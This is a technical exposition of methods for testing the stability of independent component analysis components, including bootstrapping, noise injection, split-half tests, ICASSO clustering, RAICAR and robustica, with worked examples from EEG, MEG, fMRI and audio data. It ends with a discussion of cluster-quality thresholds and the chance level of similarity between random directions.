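With JADE, the audio signals and the uniformly distributed noise had low uncertainty, but the Gaussian noises did not. With TDSEP, only the audio signals had low uncertainty, because none of the noises has any structure over time. Neither algorithm has a random step, so all five components would have appeared perfectly stable across restarts.

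The uncertainty also indicated which algorithm to use for which signal. For the audio signals, it was lower with TDSEP than with JADE, and TDSEP's true errors were below 0.01°, compared with 8° to 9° for JADE. Meinecke and colleagues got the best result by extracting the audio signals with TDSEP and then applying JADE to what remained. JADE's errors show that a component can pass the test and still be noticeably wrong.

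The same method can find unreliable stretches within a recording. Meinecke and colleagues mixed ten seconds of two audio signals, added noise to part of the mixture, and computed the uncertainty in short overlapping windows. The uncertainty rose in the noisy part and in a stretch where the two original signals happened to be correlated. Using only the reliable windows reduced the separation error from 0.024 to 0.00017 radians.

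Their main application was a magnetic recording of the brain, made with 49 sensors while 30-second periods of music and silence alternated for half an hour. They reduced the data to 23 principal components before applying ICA. None of the JADE components had low uncertainty, but three of the TDSEP components did. One was a slow drift that is always present in such measurements, and another was a measurement artefact. The third had a correlation of 0.7 with the music stimulus, while no JADE component had a correlation above about 0.3.

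This is good evidence for the third component, because ICA had no information about when the music played. It also shows that a stable component need not come from the brain. The algorithms may have differed because the recording had only 720 time points, not many more than 23² = 529, and fast methods based on non-Gaussianity need at least roughly that many. TDSEP could instead use the regular alternation, since a signal that repeats every minute is strongly correlated with itself a minute later.

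### Adding noise instead of resampling

Resampling has to preserve the structure that the algorithm uses. TDSEP relies on the order of the data points, which drawing points at random destroys. Meinecke and colleagues solved this problem by counting how often each time point t was drawn and using that count to weight the pair x(t) and x(t + τ) in the correlation at lag τ. Other algorithms would need other solutions, which is inconvenient for users who treat their ICA program as a black box.

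Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller, in *Analysing ICA Components by Injecting Noise*, therefore proposed a test that works with any ICA algorithm. They separate the data once and then blur each component y with Gaussian noise ν of the same variance:

ỹ = cos χ · y + sin χ · ν

The angle χ controls the amount of noise, from none at 0° to only noise at 90°. Harmeling and colleagues use 22.5°, at which noise makes up 15% of the variance and the kurtosis of every component falls by 27%. Components with pronounced structure should remain stable under this noise, whereas those found by chance should change.

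One stability test adds noise to the components from a first ICA run, mixes them with a random matrix, runs ICA again, and measures the angle between each original component and the closest new one. The test repeats this many times with fresh noise. A component's score is the root mean square of its angles, so a low score means the component is stable.

The random mixing matters for algorithms whose results depend on the starting point. Without it, an algorithm that starts from the data as given would begin at the old solution and might stay there even if other optima existed. The bootstrap of Meinecke and colleagues could have this problem, because it also starts from separated signals and does not mix them again.

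A follow-up by the same team, *Injecting noise for analysing the stability of ICA components* (2004), interprets the method as an estimate of curvature. Let σ be the noise level, and let *d* measure how far the new solution is from the old one, with a minimum of zero when they agree. The noise has a mean of zero, so its first-order effect averages out, and the average of *d* is approximately σ² times a constant that describes how sharply *d* rises as the data change. A large constant means that a small disturbance moves the components a long way.

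This justifies ranking components by their scores, but it doesn't turn a score into an expected error. To relate scores to errors, Harmeling and colleagues used a simulation with two sound signals. They estimated the components from 100 stretches of the sounds and compared the true variation across those estimates with the score from a single stretch. At a noise level of 22.5°, the score roughly matched the true variation for three algorithms. The match depends strongly on the noise level, and two sounds are limited evidence for choosing that level. Harmeling and colleagues also acknowledge that their method lacks the mathematical theory that supports the bootstrap.

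They also applied it to an eight-channel recording of the heartbeats of a pregnant woman and her child. JADE did best here, with six components that typically moved by less than half a degree. Four of the eight components contained the mother's heartbeat and two the child's. TDSEP, which had done better on the magnetic recording, did not extract the heartbeats well. No algorithm is the most stable on all data, so the comparison has to be repeated for each kind of recording.

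### Two unstable components in a stable plane

For a sine and a cosine wave of the same frequency, ICA scores every pair of perpendicular axes equally well. If all angles are equally likely, each wave typically moves by about 26° between runs, and a test of individual components rejects both. The plane that the two waves span is still stable, because every rotated pair lies in it.

To find such planes, Harmeling and colleagues compute a grouping matrix. Let uᵢⱼ be the weight of original component j in new component i, with the weights of each new component scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The entry for two original components j and k is the average over all runs of

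Σᵢ |uᵢⱼ| |uᵢₖ|

This sum is large if j and k both contribute strongly to the same new component. For two components that rotate into each other by an angle φ, it is

|cos φ · sin φ| + |sin φ · cos φ| = |sin 2φ|,

which is 0 without rotation and 1 at 45°. If all angles are equally likely, the average is 0.64. For a sine wave and a speech signal, which ICA separates cleanly, the entry is close to 0.

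Harmeling and colleagues tested the matrix on a mixture of seven signals: speech, music, a sine, a cosine, uniform noise and two Gaussian noises. They used JADE, TDSEP and a version of SEPAGAUS that relies only on changes in variance over time.

| Algorithm | Stable components | Groups of unstable components |
|---|---|---|
| JADE | Speech, music, evenly distributed noise | Sine and cosine; the two Gaussian noises |
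| TDSEP | Speech, music | Sine and cosine; all three noises |
| SEPAGAUS | Speech, music | Sine, cosine and all three noises |

The scores of single components were similar for TDSEP and SEPAGAUS, since both found two stable components and five unstable ones. Only the grouping matrix showed that TDSEP had separated the waves from the noises. Harmeling also measured the angle between whole subspaces in different runs, which was much smaller than the angles of the components within them.

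Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues (2002), in *A resampling approach to estimate the stability of one-dimensional or multidimensional independent components*, extended the bootstrap in the same way. The extension needs only the angles. In the example with three components, the angle α₁₂ has high variance and the other two have low variance, so components 1 and 2 span a stable plane.

An analyst can use such a plane as a whole, because rotating the axes changes the two signals and their directions but not the sum of their contributions to the recording. Removing both components therefore has the same effect in every run, but the effect of removing only one depends on the run. Interpreting a single component's time course is also unsafe, because another run would give a different time course.

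The grouping matrix does not show why the axes are unstable. The sine and cosine form one group and the two Gaussian noises form another, although only the sine and cosine depend on each other. The mutual information test of Stögbauer and colleagues can distinguish the two cases.

### Time points, blocks, trials or subjects

The ordinary bootstrap assumes that the data points are independent, but successive EEG samples are not. At 250 samples per second, a 44-millisecond stretch contains 11 samples, and the probability that a resample omits all of them is 0.37¹¹, or about 1 in 60,000. A resample of a ten-minute recording therefore lacks only two or three such stretches. Because it contains nearly the same information as the original, the runs agree too well.

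The size of the error depends on how similar neighbouring samples are. If ten successive samples contain only as much information as one independent sample, a bootstrap of single time points underestimates the standard deviation of the components by a factor of about 3 (√10).

Many recordings consist of trials, such as the second or so around each stimulus. Drawing whole trials with replacement leaves out about 37% of them and keeps the samples within each drawn trial in order. In *RELICA*, Artoni, Menicucci and colleagues (2014) consider the trial the correct unit to resample in such data. They note that drawing single time points gives tighter clusters of components but overestimates how stable the components are.

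A continuous recording has no trials to resample, but the analyst can cut it into blocks and resample those. The blocks should be long enough to be nearly independent of each other and numerous enough to resample, but these requirements can conflict. In the half-hour recording with music and silence, a block would have to last at least a minute to contain both conditions, which leaves no more than 30 blocks.

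RELICA is a procedure for testing the stability of the components of one person's EEG. Artoni and colleagues applied it to 71-electrode recordings from 14 people performing a memory task. For each person, they ran infomax on 150 bootstrap resamples of the trials, each time from a new random start, and grouped the resulting components into 71 clusters. They based this part of the procedure on ICASSO, which can vary the starting points, the data or both.

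RELICA then gives each cluster two scores. One is the cluster quality index, the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity to all other estimates. The other is dipolarity, which measures how well a single small current source inside the head explains the component's pattern on the scalp. An average of 15 of the 71 components passed both thresholds, which were 95% for the quality index and 85% for dipolarity.

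The two scores were only weakly related (R² = 0.25). In one recording, interference from the power supply formed one of the tightest clusters, so selecting components by stability alone would have kept it. Its dipolarity was low, as expected of a signal from outside the brain.

Artoni and colleagues also compared infomax with FastICA. Across the 14 recordings, the median quality index was 90% for infomax and 81% for FastICA, and about a fifth of the FastICA runs did not converge. Pontifex and colleagues had also found infomax more stable when they reran both algorithms on unchanged data. Because RELICA changes the data and the starting point together, it cannot show how much of the difference comes from each. To separate the two effects, an analyst can repeat the resampling with a fixed starting point.

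Artoni and colleagues excluded any run that had two components in the same cluster, because they suspected that it had not converged. Some of these runs may instead have reflected real instability, so excluding them may make the components look more stable than they are.

Subjects are the largest unit to vary. A component that appears in many people does not depend on one recording, and most studies aim to find such components. *Within-subject reliability of independent component analysis of the electroencephalogram* cites an earlier study that sorted the components of 15 people into eight groups, each of which contained components from only 9.6 people on average. A missing component is hard to interpret because it may be unstable or the person may differ from the others. Groppe and colleagues point out that differences in head shape and in the folding of the cortex can make equivalent components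 look different and unrelated ones look alike. They therefore recommend testing each person separately first.

### Comparing two halves of the data

Running ICA hundreds of times can take too long. In the RELICA study, each infomax run took almost five minutes on a fast graphics processor, so 150 runs took nearly twelve hours per person. Researchers also disagree on how many runs are enough. Himberg and colleagues used 15 in their demonstration, and Harmeling told Groppe and colleagues that he often starts with 100 and would ideally continue until the grouping matrix stops changing. A standard textbook on the bootstrap recommends 1,000 for confidence intervals.

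Groppe and colleagues need only three runs, one on the full data and one on each half. They put the odd-numbered trials of each experimental condition in one half and the even-numbered trials in the other, so both halves contain the same conditions and are equally affected by the participant's growing tiredness. They match each component from the full data with one from each half, and count it as reliable if all three have similar scalp patterns and time courses.

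Both the scalp patterns and the time courses of components need to be compared across runs. In one participant's data, components related to eye movements had nearly the same scalp pattern across 100 bootstrap runs but less consistent time courses. Components related to noise at a single electrode had more consistent time courses than scalp patterns.

They also pair components differently from the Hungarian algorithm, matching the two most similar scalp patterns first, setting them aside and repeating. The Hungarian algorithm minimises the total distance, so it tended to break up very similar pairs to avoid very dissimilar ones, which is a problem when some components have no real counterpart.

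Splitting the data makes the test stricter. The error of an estimated direction falls with the square root of the sample size, so each half has an error about 1.4 times that of the full data. Since the errors in the two halves are independent, the two estimates typically differ by twice the error of the full estimate. A component that ICA can barely find in the full data may therefore fail the test.

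Groppe and colleagues compared the split-half method with 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the trials. They used 64-channel recordings from 16 people who counted rare targets on a screen, and a slightly looser criterion than in the full test. On average, 45 of the 64 components were reliable with the bootstrap and 44 with the split halves, a difference well within chance. The two methods also largely agreed on which components were most stable. Groppe and colleagues expect the bootstrap to do better on small or noisy data sets. With the stricter criterion that all three components must match, 33 of 64 passed in the participant they describe in detail.

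The share of reliable components also fell with less data. It was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of time points divided by the square of the number of channels. This fits the theory that fast algorithms need about n² data points for n channels, although the share rose gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. A test that varied only the starting point could have missed this effect.

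Groppe and colleagues also used the test to find a problem with data preparation. One participant had only 9 reliable components out of 30, despite a long recording, and neither removing outliers nor switching to SOBI helped. The cause was the common step of subtracting the average voltage in the tenth of a second before each stimulus. When they subtracted the average of the whole trial instead, 25 components were reliable. The change increased the number of reliable components in all 48 data sets they tried, by more than 26% on average.

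The split-half method of Groppe and colleagues tests only single components, so it would reject a sine and a cosine even though the plane they span is stable. It also cannot detect slow changes in a component during the session, because it compares odd trials with even ones. Comparing the beginning of the recording with the end would detect such changes.

### Which test answers which question

Restarts are a sensible first step, because studying the effect of the sample is of little use if the algorithm gives inconsistent results on one data set. After that, the choice depends on what the analyst wants to generalise to. None of the tests can detect an error that all runs share, such as the shift in the optimum that measurement noise causes.

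| What changes between runs | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, same data | Does the search always reach the same optimum? | Sampling error; algorithms without a random step always pass |
| Bootstrap of single time points | Would a new sample of independent points give the same components? | Part of the sampling error, if neighbouring points are similar |
| Bootstrap of trials or blocks | Would a new recording under the same conditions give the same components? | Other optima, if every run starts near the same solution |
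| Trials and starting points together, as in RELICA | Does the component survive both kinds of change? | Which of the two made it unstable |
| Added noise | How easily does a small disturbance move the component, and with which others does it mix? | The size of the actual error, unless the noise level is well chosen |
| Odd and even trials | Do two separate halves of the data give the same component? | Weak components that need all the data; slow changes; stable planes |
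| Subjects | Does the component occur in other people? | Whether a missing component is unstable or the person is different |

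## Matching and clustering components across runs with ICASSO

Fifteen runs with twenty components each give 300 estimates, and the analyst has to work out which of them represent the same component. Matching the runs two at a time would take 105 comparisons, and the results could contradict each other. For example, a component from run 1 may match one from run 2, which matches one from run 3, but a direct comparison of runs 1 and 3 may match the first and third components to different ones.

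ICASSO avoids this problem by pooling the estimates from all runs and grouping them by similarity, regardless of which run they came from. Estimates of a component that most runs find form a tight cluster, while those of an unreliable component are scattered. Himberg and Hyvärinen wrote the program in MATLAB for use with FastICA, but the procedure works with any method whose estimates can be compared for similarity.

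### Running ICA and pooling the estimates

The user first chooses the settings of FastICA, such as the measure of non-Gaussianity, and then whether to vary the starting point, the data or both. *SPARK-ICA*, an analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data, used ICASSO with new starting points only, so its scores measure algorithmic reliability. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* instead resampled its 1,084 people, drawing 1,084 with replacement for each run. Both studies report the same index, but a high value is harder to reach in the second.

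ICASSO also has a function that runs the whole procedure in one call. According to Himberg and Hyvärinen's list of functions, it always changes both the starting point and the data. As in RELICA, users then cannot tell which of the two caused a low score. To separate the effects, they have to call the functions for the individual steps.

More runs give a better picture of how stable the components are, but the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of estimates. Helsinki University of Technology's *Icasso documentation* suggests about 50 runs for 15 components, which makes 750 estimates, and says that the program can handle 1,000 to 2,000. The RELICA study used 150 runs of 71 components for each person, or 10,650 estimates, so the limit probably reflects the computers available when the documentation was written.

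A run does not have to return every component. FastICA can stop after estimating one component, and different random starts will lead it to different components. The pooled estimates still form several clusters, even though each run contributed only one estimate.

### Measuring similarity

ICASSO measures the similarity σ between two component estimates as the absolute correlation between their signals, so sign and scale do not affect it. The order of components within each run does not matter either, because ICASSO pools the estimates from all runs before clustering them.

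The program can calculate these correlations without computing the signals. Each estimate is a row w of an unmixing matrix, and its signal is wx. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the covariance of signals i and j is wᵢΣwⱼᵀ. Let W now contain the rows from all runs. A single product gives every covariance at once:

R = WΣWᵀ

For 300 estimates from 20-dimensional data, W has 300 rows and 20 columns, however long the recording is.

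If every run used the same data, all signals have a variance of one and the entries of R are already correlations. In a bootstrap run, the signals have a variance of one on that run's resample, but not exactly one on the original data. Bootstrapping therefore needs an extra normalisation, as *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* mentions.

### Building and cutting the tree

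To cluster the estimates, ICASSO first converts each similarity σ into a distance, 1 − σ. It then builds a tree from the bottom up, starting with each estimate as its own cluster and repeatedly joining the two closest clusters until only one is left.

A small example shows the procedure. Three runs return two components each, which we can label A1 and B1, A2 and B2, and A3 and B3. ICASSO does not know these labels and has to find the groups itself. The similarities are:

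- A1 and A2: 0.95; A1 and A3: 0.94; A2 and A3: 0.96
- B1 and B2: 0.5; B1 and B3: 0.6; B2 and B3: 0.4
- any A and any B: 0.1

| Step | Clusters joined | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A2 and A3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | A1 and the pair A2, A3 | 0.055 |
| 3 | B1 and B3 | 0.40 |
| 4 | B2 and the pair B1, B3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | All three A and all three B | 0.90 |

Stopping before step 5 leaves two clusters, one with every A and one with every B. Stopping before step 4 leaves three, because B2 is still a separate cluster.

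In steps 2, 4 and 5, at least one of the clusters has more than one member, so the program needs a rule for the distance between clusters. ICASSO uses average linkage, which averages the distances between all pairs with one estimate from each cluster. In step 4, for instance, B2 is 0.5 from B1 and 0.6 from B3, so its distance from the cluster of B1 and B3 is 0.55.

Himberg and Hyvärinen considered two other common rules, single linkage and complete linkage. Single linkage uses only the closest pair and is generally more sensitive to noise. Suppose two components rotate into each other, and the pool contains estimates at 0°, 15°, 30° and so on up to 90°. Neighbouring estimates have a similarity of 0.97, so single linkage would chain them all into one cluster, although the first and last have a similarity of zero. Complete linkage uses the most distant pair, and in their tests it began to join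 clusters inconsistently when they asked for fewer clusters than the data had dimensions.

ICASSO groups the estimates in a tree because its levels are nested. Every cluster at a coarse level is a union of clusters at a finer level, so the user can move up and down the tree without repeating the analysis. By default, ICASSO cuts the tree into as many clusters as the data has dimensions. If every run extracts that many components and finds the same ones, each cluster will contain one estimate from every run. The user can also choose a different number of clusters.

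### Calculating the cluster quality index by hand

Each cluster gets a cluster quality index, Iq, which is its average inner similarity minus its average similarity to all other estimates. For a cluster C with n estimates, and n′ estimates outside it, the formula is

Iq(C) = (1/n²) Σ σᵢⱼ (i and j in C) − (1/(n·n′)) Σ σᵢⱼ (i in C, j outside C)

The first sum includes each estimate's similarity to itself, which is 1. For cluster A, the sum therefore has nine terms, three from self-pairs and six from the three pairs of different estimates, each counted twice.

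Inner average of A: (3 × 1 + 2 × (0.95 + 0.94 + 0.96)) / 9 = 8.7 / 9 ≈ 0.97

Inner average of B: (3 × 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4)) / 9 = 6 / 9 ≈ 0.67

The average similarity to the other cluster is 0.1 for both, so Iq is about 0.87 for A and 0.57 for B. Without the self-pairs, the values would be 0.85 and 0.40.

The self-pairs thus help loose clusters more than tight ones. If the real pairs have an average similarity r, the inner average is

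r + (1 − r)/n

The second term is the amount the self-pairs add. For r = 0.5, it is 0.17 with three estimates, 0.03 with fifteen and 0.005 with a hundred. It is negligible for large clusters, but a cluster with one estimate has only the self-pair.

Suppose run 3 goes wrong and returns an estimate C instead of B3, and C has a similarity of only 0.1 to all the others. Cutting the tree into three clusters then gives the following scores.

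| Cluster | Found in | Average similarity of real pairs | Iq |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 3 of 3 runs | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| B1, B2 | 2 of 3 runs | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| C | 1 of 3 runs | None | 0.90 |

The estimate that only one run found ranks first under the published formula. B's score has also risen from 0.57 to 0.65, although one fewer run found it and the estimates from the remaining two runs are no more similar than before.

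If 2 of 15 runs end at the same wrong solution and return almost identical estimates, their cluster can score close to 1 whether or not self-pairs are included. Iq measures how similar the estimates in a cluster are and how different they are from the rest, but not what share of runs found the component. Reports of Iq therefore also need to give the number of runs represented in each cluster.

Users can easily overlook that Iq alone does not show how many runs extracted a component. *Exploring Frequency-Dependent Brain Networks from Ongoing EEG Using Spatial ICA* ran ICA 100 times for each person and interpreted an Iq near 1 as a sign that almost every run had extracted the component. This is true only if the cluster has about 100 members from different runs.

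Programs differ in how they score a cluster that contains a single estimate. ICASSO's own function for the index departs from the published formula and returns "not a number" for such a cluster, though it still scores a cluster of two. The Python package stabilized-ica is a newer implementation of the same procedure. Its guide, *Icasso algorithm*, includes self-pairs in the formula and makes no exception for single estimates. It also describes each cluster as having one component per run, which average linkage does not guarantee. The package's reference page, *sica.base.StabilizedICA*, lists the final components and their scores among the outputs but not the cluster sizes, so users have to find the sizes another way.

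### A high score for two undetermined components

The second half of the formula can also mislead, because it averages over everything outside the cluster. If two components rotate freely into each other, like the sine and cosine waves in the earlier experiments, their estimates are spread evenly over all directions in a plane, with no natural boundary between them.

The tree still has to divide them somewhere. If it splits them into two equal halves, the average similarity is 0.81 between estimates in the same half and 0.46 between estimates in different halves. If the data contain no other components, each half has an Iq of 0.81 − 0.46 = 0.35, which is clearly poor.

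If the data also contain 18 stable components that have no similarity to these two, only one nineteenth of the estimates outside each half belong to the other half, so the average outer similarity falls to 0.46/19, or about 0.02. The Iq of each half rises to 0.79, although the half's direction is as arbitrary as before. Low scores are therefore easier to interpret than moderately high ones. The analyst also needs to know which clusters resemble each other, and ICASSO shows this in a plot.

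### Drawing the estimates in two dimensions

The plot shows every estimate as a point, with an outline around each cluster. Points that are close together represent similar estimates, so a perfectly stable component appears as a single point. Lines connect similar estimates, and the thickness or colour of a line shows how similar the two estimates are. For the two rotating components, the plot would show two wide clusters joined by many lines indicating high similarity.

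No two-dimensional plot can preserve all the distances between 300 estimates. Himberg and Hyvärinen compared several projection methods by their trustworthiness, which measures whether points that look close in the plot really are close. Curvilinear component analysis did best for small and medium-sized neighbourhoods, which matter most for recognising clusters. They also considered self-organising maps, but these arrange points on a regular grid, where too many of the lines would overlap.

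For the plot, ICASSO uses the distance √(1 − σ) instead of 1 − σ, so that very tight clusters can be told apart from fairly tight ones. With 1 − σ, similarities of 0.99 and 0.96 become distances of 0.01 and 0.04, both tiny next to the maximum of 1. With the square root, they become 0.1 and 0.2. In Himberg and Hyvärinen's tests, the square root made the projection slightly less trustworthy, but they accepted that for the clearer picture.

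The stabilized-ica package uses the same square-root distance and offers multidimensional scaling, t-SNE and UMAP for projection. According to its reference page, the distances between clusters have no real meaning with t-SNE or UMAP. Multidimensional scaling is therefore the better choice for finding clusters that mix with each other, even though it is slower.

### Choosing one estimate from each cluster

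ICASSO returns the centrotype of each cluster, which is the estimate with the highest total similarity to the other members. The centrotype of cluster A is A2, with a total of 1.91, compared with 1.89 for A1 and 1.90 for A3. The centrotype of cluster B is B1, with a total of 1.1.

Averaging all members of a cluster is an alternative to using its centrotype, and ICASSO has functions for it. Averaging requires consistent signs, because an estimate and its negative would cancel out. The centrotype needs no sign correction and is always a solution that ICA returned. According to the documentation from Helsinki University of Technology, the centre of a cluster is more reliable than an estimate from an arbitrary run. This is plausible, since a failed run rarely ends up in the middle of a cluster. However, if only the starting point changed between runs, every estimate contains the same sampling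 error, and neither the centrotype nor the average can remove it.

The final components usually come from different runs, so they may be slightly correlated, whereas the components of a single FastICA run are exactly uncorrelated. Users who need uncorrelated signals have to decorrelate them afterwards. ICASSO calculates the mixing matrix as the pseudoinverse of the matrix of all the centrotypes' unmixing rows. When these rows describe correlated signals, each column of the mixing matrix depends on all the rows. The sensor pattern of a stable component can therefore change a little when an unstable component changes.

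### Eye movements, a heartbeat and a digital watch

Himberg and Hyvärinen tested ICASSO on a two-minute magnetoencephalography (MEG) recording of the brain's magnetic fields. It had 122 channels and 17,730 time points. The recording was a good test because it contained several strong signals of known origin. The participant had moved their eyes, blinked and clenched their teeth, and a digital watch had added interference.

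They reduced the data to 20 dimensions with PCA and ran FastICA 15 times, estimating all components in parallel. This gave 300 estimates, which they divided into 20 clusters. They repeated the procedure five times in each of three settings: random starts with kurtosis, random starts with tanh, and random starts together with bootstrapping.

In the repetition that they describe in detail, which used random starts and kurtosis, the clusters with the highest Iq were as follows.

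| Rank | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Eye movements |
| 3 | Heartbeat |
| 4 | Unknown |
| 5 and 6 | Muscles used for biting |
| 7 | Digital watch |
| 8 to 11 | Unknown |

The scores dropped more steeply after the eleventh cluster. The first four clusters stayed in the top four in every repetition, and only the first two occasionally changed places. The next seven usually stayed in the top eleven, but the biting components were less reliable, especially with tanh.

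The fourth component was as stable as the eye movements and the heartbeat in repeated tests and under other settings, but Himberg and Hyvärinen knew of no physiological explanation for it. Its stability was a reason to investigate it, but they did not conclude that it came from the brain. Whether such a component is more likely to be genuine is a separate question.

The known artefacts show that ICASSO ranks strong, distinct sources highly. They are an easy case, since eye movements and heartbeats produce much larger signals than most brain activity. The test gives less information about weak sources, because nobody knew which low-ranking clusters corresponded to real sources.

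Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito (2004), in *Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time series via clustering and visualization*, extended the tests to fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. In both kinds of data, the components they expected were reliable, and so were some others without an obvious interpretation. They recommended looking for the physical or technical cause of these unexplained components.

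### Repeating the test

Khiara (2022) repeated the MEG test in *Comparing the Reliability of Independent Component Analysis Algorithms for Neuroimaging Time Series*, using the same recording, the same three settings and 15 runs, and got similar results. The same four components again ranked highest in every setting, and the biting components were again most stable with random starts and kurtosis. The table shows the range of Iq over the 20 clusters.

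| What changed between runs | Measure of non-Gaussianity | Highest Iq | Lowest Iq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Kurtosis | 0.999 | 0.669 |
| Starting point | tanh | 0.999 | 0.687 |
| Starting point and data | Kurtosis | 0.986 | 0.544 |

When only the starting points changed between runs, nine or more clusters had an Iq of almost exactly 1. When the data were also bootstrapped, only two clusters had an Iq close to 1. Khiara concludes that random starts with kurtosis give the most reliable components and that the third setting may not suit MEG data.

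A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the third setting is a harder test than the first. Both use the same algorithm and measure of non-Gaussianity, but in the third the data change too. Even this test may be too lenient, since ICASSO's bootstrap draws single time points. To tell which measure works better, the two must be compared under the same kind of variation, as in the first two rows. The difference there is small and depends on the clusters considered. Tanh gave more clusters with scores near 1, but kurtosis gave higher scores for the last five.

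Khiara also analysed fMRI recordings of three people who responded to visual stimuli, using ten runs with 17 components. Bootstrapping again lowered the scores, and the last seven components fell below 0.8. One of the four most stable components under random starts also dropped out of the top four. On these data, kurtosis gave clearly more stable components than tanh, which fits the earlier finding that the better measure depends on the distributions of the sources.

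### Other ways of combining runs

RAICAR (ranking and averaging independent component analysis by reproducibility), which Yang and colleagues introduced for fMRI in 2008, differs from ICASSO in how it groups components and computes the final estimate. Like ICASSO, it repeats ICA from different starting points and calculates the absolute correlations between all estimates. It then aligns the runs so that each group contains one component from every run, and ranks the groups by the correlations between their members. Finally, it averages the members of each group, leaving out those that match the others poorly.

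RAICAR compares only estimates from different runs, so an estimate's similarity to itself cannot raise its rank. In the example with the failed run, the average correlation between runs would be 0.95 for A. The stray estimate C would be grouped with components from the other two runs that hardly resemble it, so its average would be close to 0.1, compared with an Iq of 0.90. However, every group must include a member from every run, even if the component is missing from some runs, so RAICAR has to be selective when it averages.

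ICASSO does not require each cluster to contain exactly one component from each run, so two components from the same run can end up in one cluster while another cluster has none from that run. This makes the clusters harder to compare, but it can be informative. For example, if a component splits in two in some runs, both parts may join the same cluster, which will then have more members than there were runs.

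The stabilized-ica package keeps ICASSO's clustering, index and centrotypes but has different defaults. It changes only the starting point between runs unless the user asks for bootstrapping, so a user who switches from ICASSO's one-call function to stabilized-ica with default settings will usually see higher scores, even if the components are no more stable. Bootstrapping is optional because whitening every resample can take a long time on large data sets, so the package also offers a faster bootstrap. It supports ICA algorithms besides FastICA as well.

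Another Python package, robustica, replaces the clustering method. By default it uses DBSCAN, which forms clusters where many points lie close together and leaves out isolated points. According to the Centre for Genomic Regulation's *robustica package*, it runs FastICA 100 times and sets the minimum number of neighbouring estimates for a dense region to half the number of runs, so an estimate found in only one run cannot form a cluster. The number of final components is not fixed. In the example in *Fully customizable robust Independent Component Analysis (ICA)*, the package's introduction, the user asks for ten components and gets three.

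The robustica package also compares estimates by Euclidean distance, after giving matching estimates the same sign. For two zero-mean signals of the same length, the squared distance is proportional to 1 − r, where r is their correlation, so distance and correlation rank pairs by similarity in the same order once the signs match. The package then averages each cluster to get the final components and reports how much the cluster's members vary.

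DBSCAN prevents a stray estimate from ranking first, but it returns only components that have already passed a stability test, so their high scores are partly due to selection. Judging the whole decomposition also requires knowing how many of the requested components are missing.

| Method | What changes by default | How it groups estimates | What it returns | What happens to an estimate that only one run found |
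|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICASSO, in one call | Starting point and data | Average linkage, fixed number of clusters | Centrotype | May form its own cluster, without a score |
| RAICAR | Starting point | One component from every run | Average of the members that agree | Gets a low rank |
| stabilized-ica | Starting point | Average linkage, fixed number of clusters | Centrotype | May form its own cluster and score highly by the formula |
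| robustica | Starting point | DBSCAN, variable number of clusters | Average | Left out |

None of these methods calculates how similar the estimates would be by chance. Hyvärinen later developed a test that does, described in *ISCTEST*. The user applies ICA separately to several data sets, such as recordings of different people or two halves of one recording. The program then clusters the components and identifies those that are more similar across the data sets than chance would explain.

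## Setting thresholds and chance levels

ICASSO ranks components by their cluster quality index, Iq, but users have to decide where to set the cut-off. Himberg and Hyvärinen looked for a knee, a point where the ranked scores start to fall more steeply. The documentation from Helsinki University of Technology also presents Iq as a way to rank estimates and gives no cut-off, but many later studies use a fixed one, often 0.8.

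### Where the 0.8 cut-off comes from

The cut-off is based on precedent. Smart, Yttredahl and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, applied ICA to brain scans of 23 people and cited two earlier imaging studies for the threshold of 0.8. They gave no other reason for it, but all three of their components scored above 0.95, so the threshold did not affect their results. *Mindfulness meditation increases default mode, salience, and central executive network connectivity* also required at least 0.8, in an fMRI analysis with 75 components and 20 runs. *Symmetric data-driven fusion of diffusion tensor MRI* says that most studies set the threshold between 0.8 and 0.9, and uses 0.9 for that reason. RELICA used 0.95.

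None of these works derives its threshold from an error rate. Hyvärinen, who helped create ICASSO, later wrote with Ramkumar in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (2013) that most methods for judging components either compare groups or use arbitrary thresholds with weak statistical justification.

A cut-off of 0.8 is also fairly lenient. Two signals with a correlation of 0.8 share only 64% of their variance. In the earlier example, two components that rotate freely into each other had an Iq of 0.79 among 18 stable ones. With 75 components in total, the same calculation gives

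0.81 − 0.46/74 ≈ 0.804,

so two completely arbitrary directions would pass. If the user asked for one cluster fewer and their two clusters merged, the same estimates would score 0.64 and fail. A cut-off of 0.9 would exclude them in both cases, which is a better argument for 0.9 than precedent.

### How similar unrelated directions look

A similarity threshold should at least exclude matches that arise by chance, and how similar those are depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. If the axes are chosen so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, which gives the standard deviation. In high dimensions, the distribution of the cosine is close to normal.

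Matching then picks the most similar of F candidates, so the best similarity expected by chance is roughly the expected maximum of F standard normal draws, divided by √d. For ICA, the maximum is taken over the absolute values of the draws, because the sign of a component is arbitrary.

| Setting | Dimensions (d) | Candidates (F) | Expected maximum of F draws | Best match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
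| ICA with 20 components | 20 | 20 | 2.17 | 0.48 |
| ICA with 64 components | 64 | 64 | 2.59 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features | 768 | 16,384 | 3.97 | 0.14 |

The autoencoder has about 800 times as many candidates as the smallest ICA example, but this less than doubles the expected maximum. The number of dimensions has a larger effect, since √768 is about six times √20.

The same threshold therefore means different things in the two settings. With 20 ICA components, a random direction has a best match of 0.5 or more about 40% of the time. With the autoencoder, this would practically never happen, because 0.5 is almost 14 standard deviations from zero. A best match of 0.3 is uninformative in the ICA case. If the 20 candidates are uncorrelated and span the whole space, their squared similarities to any direction add up to 1, so the best match is at least 1/√20, or about 0.22.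 For the autoencoder, 0.3 is more than twice the chance level, though still far from a close match.

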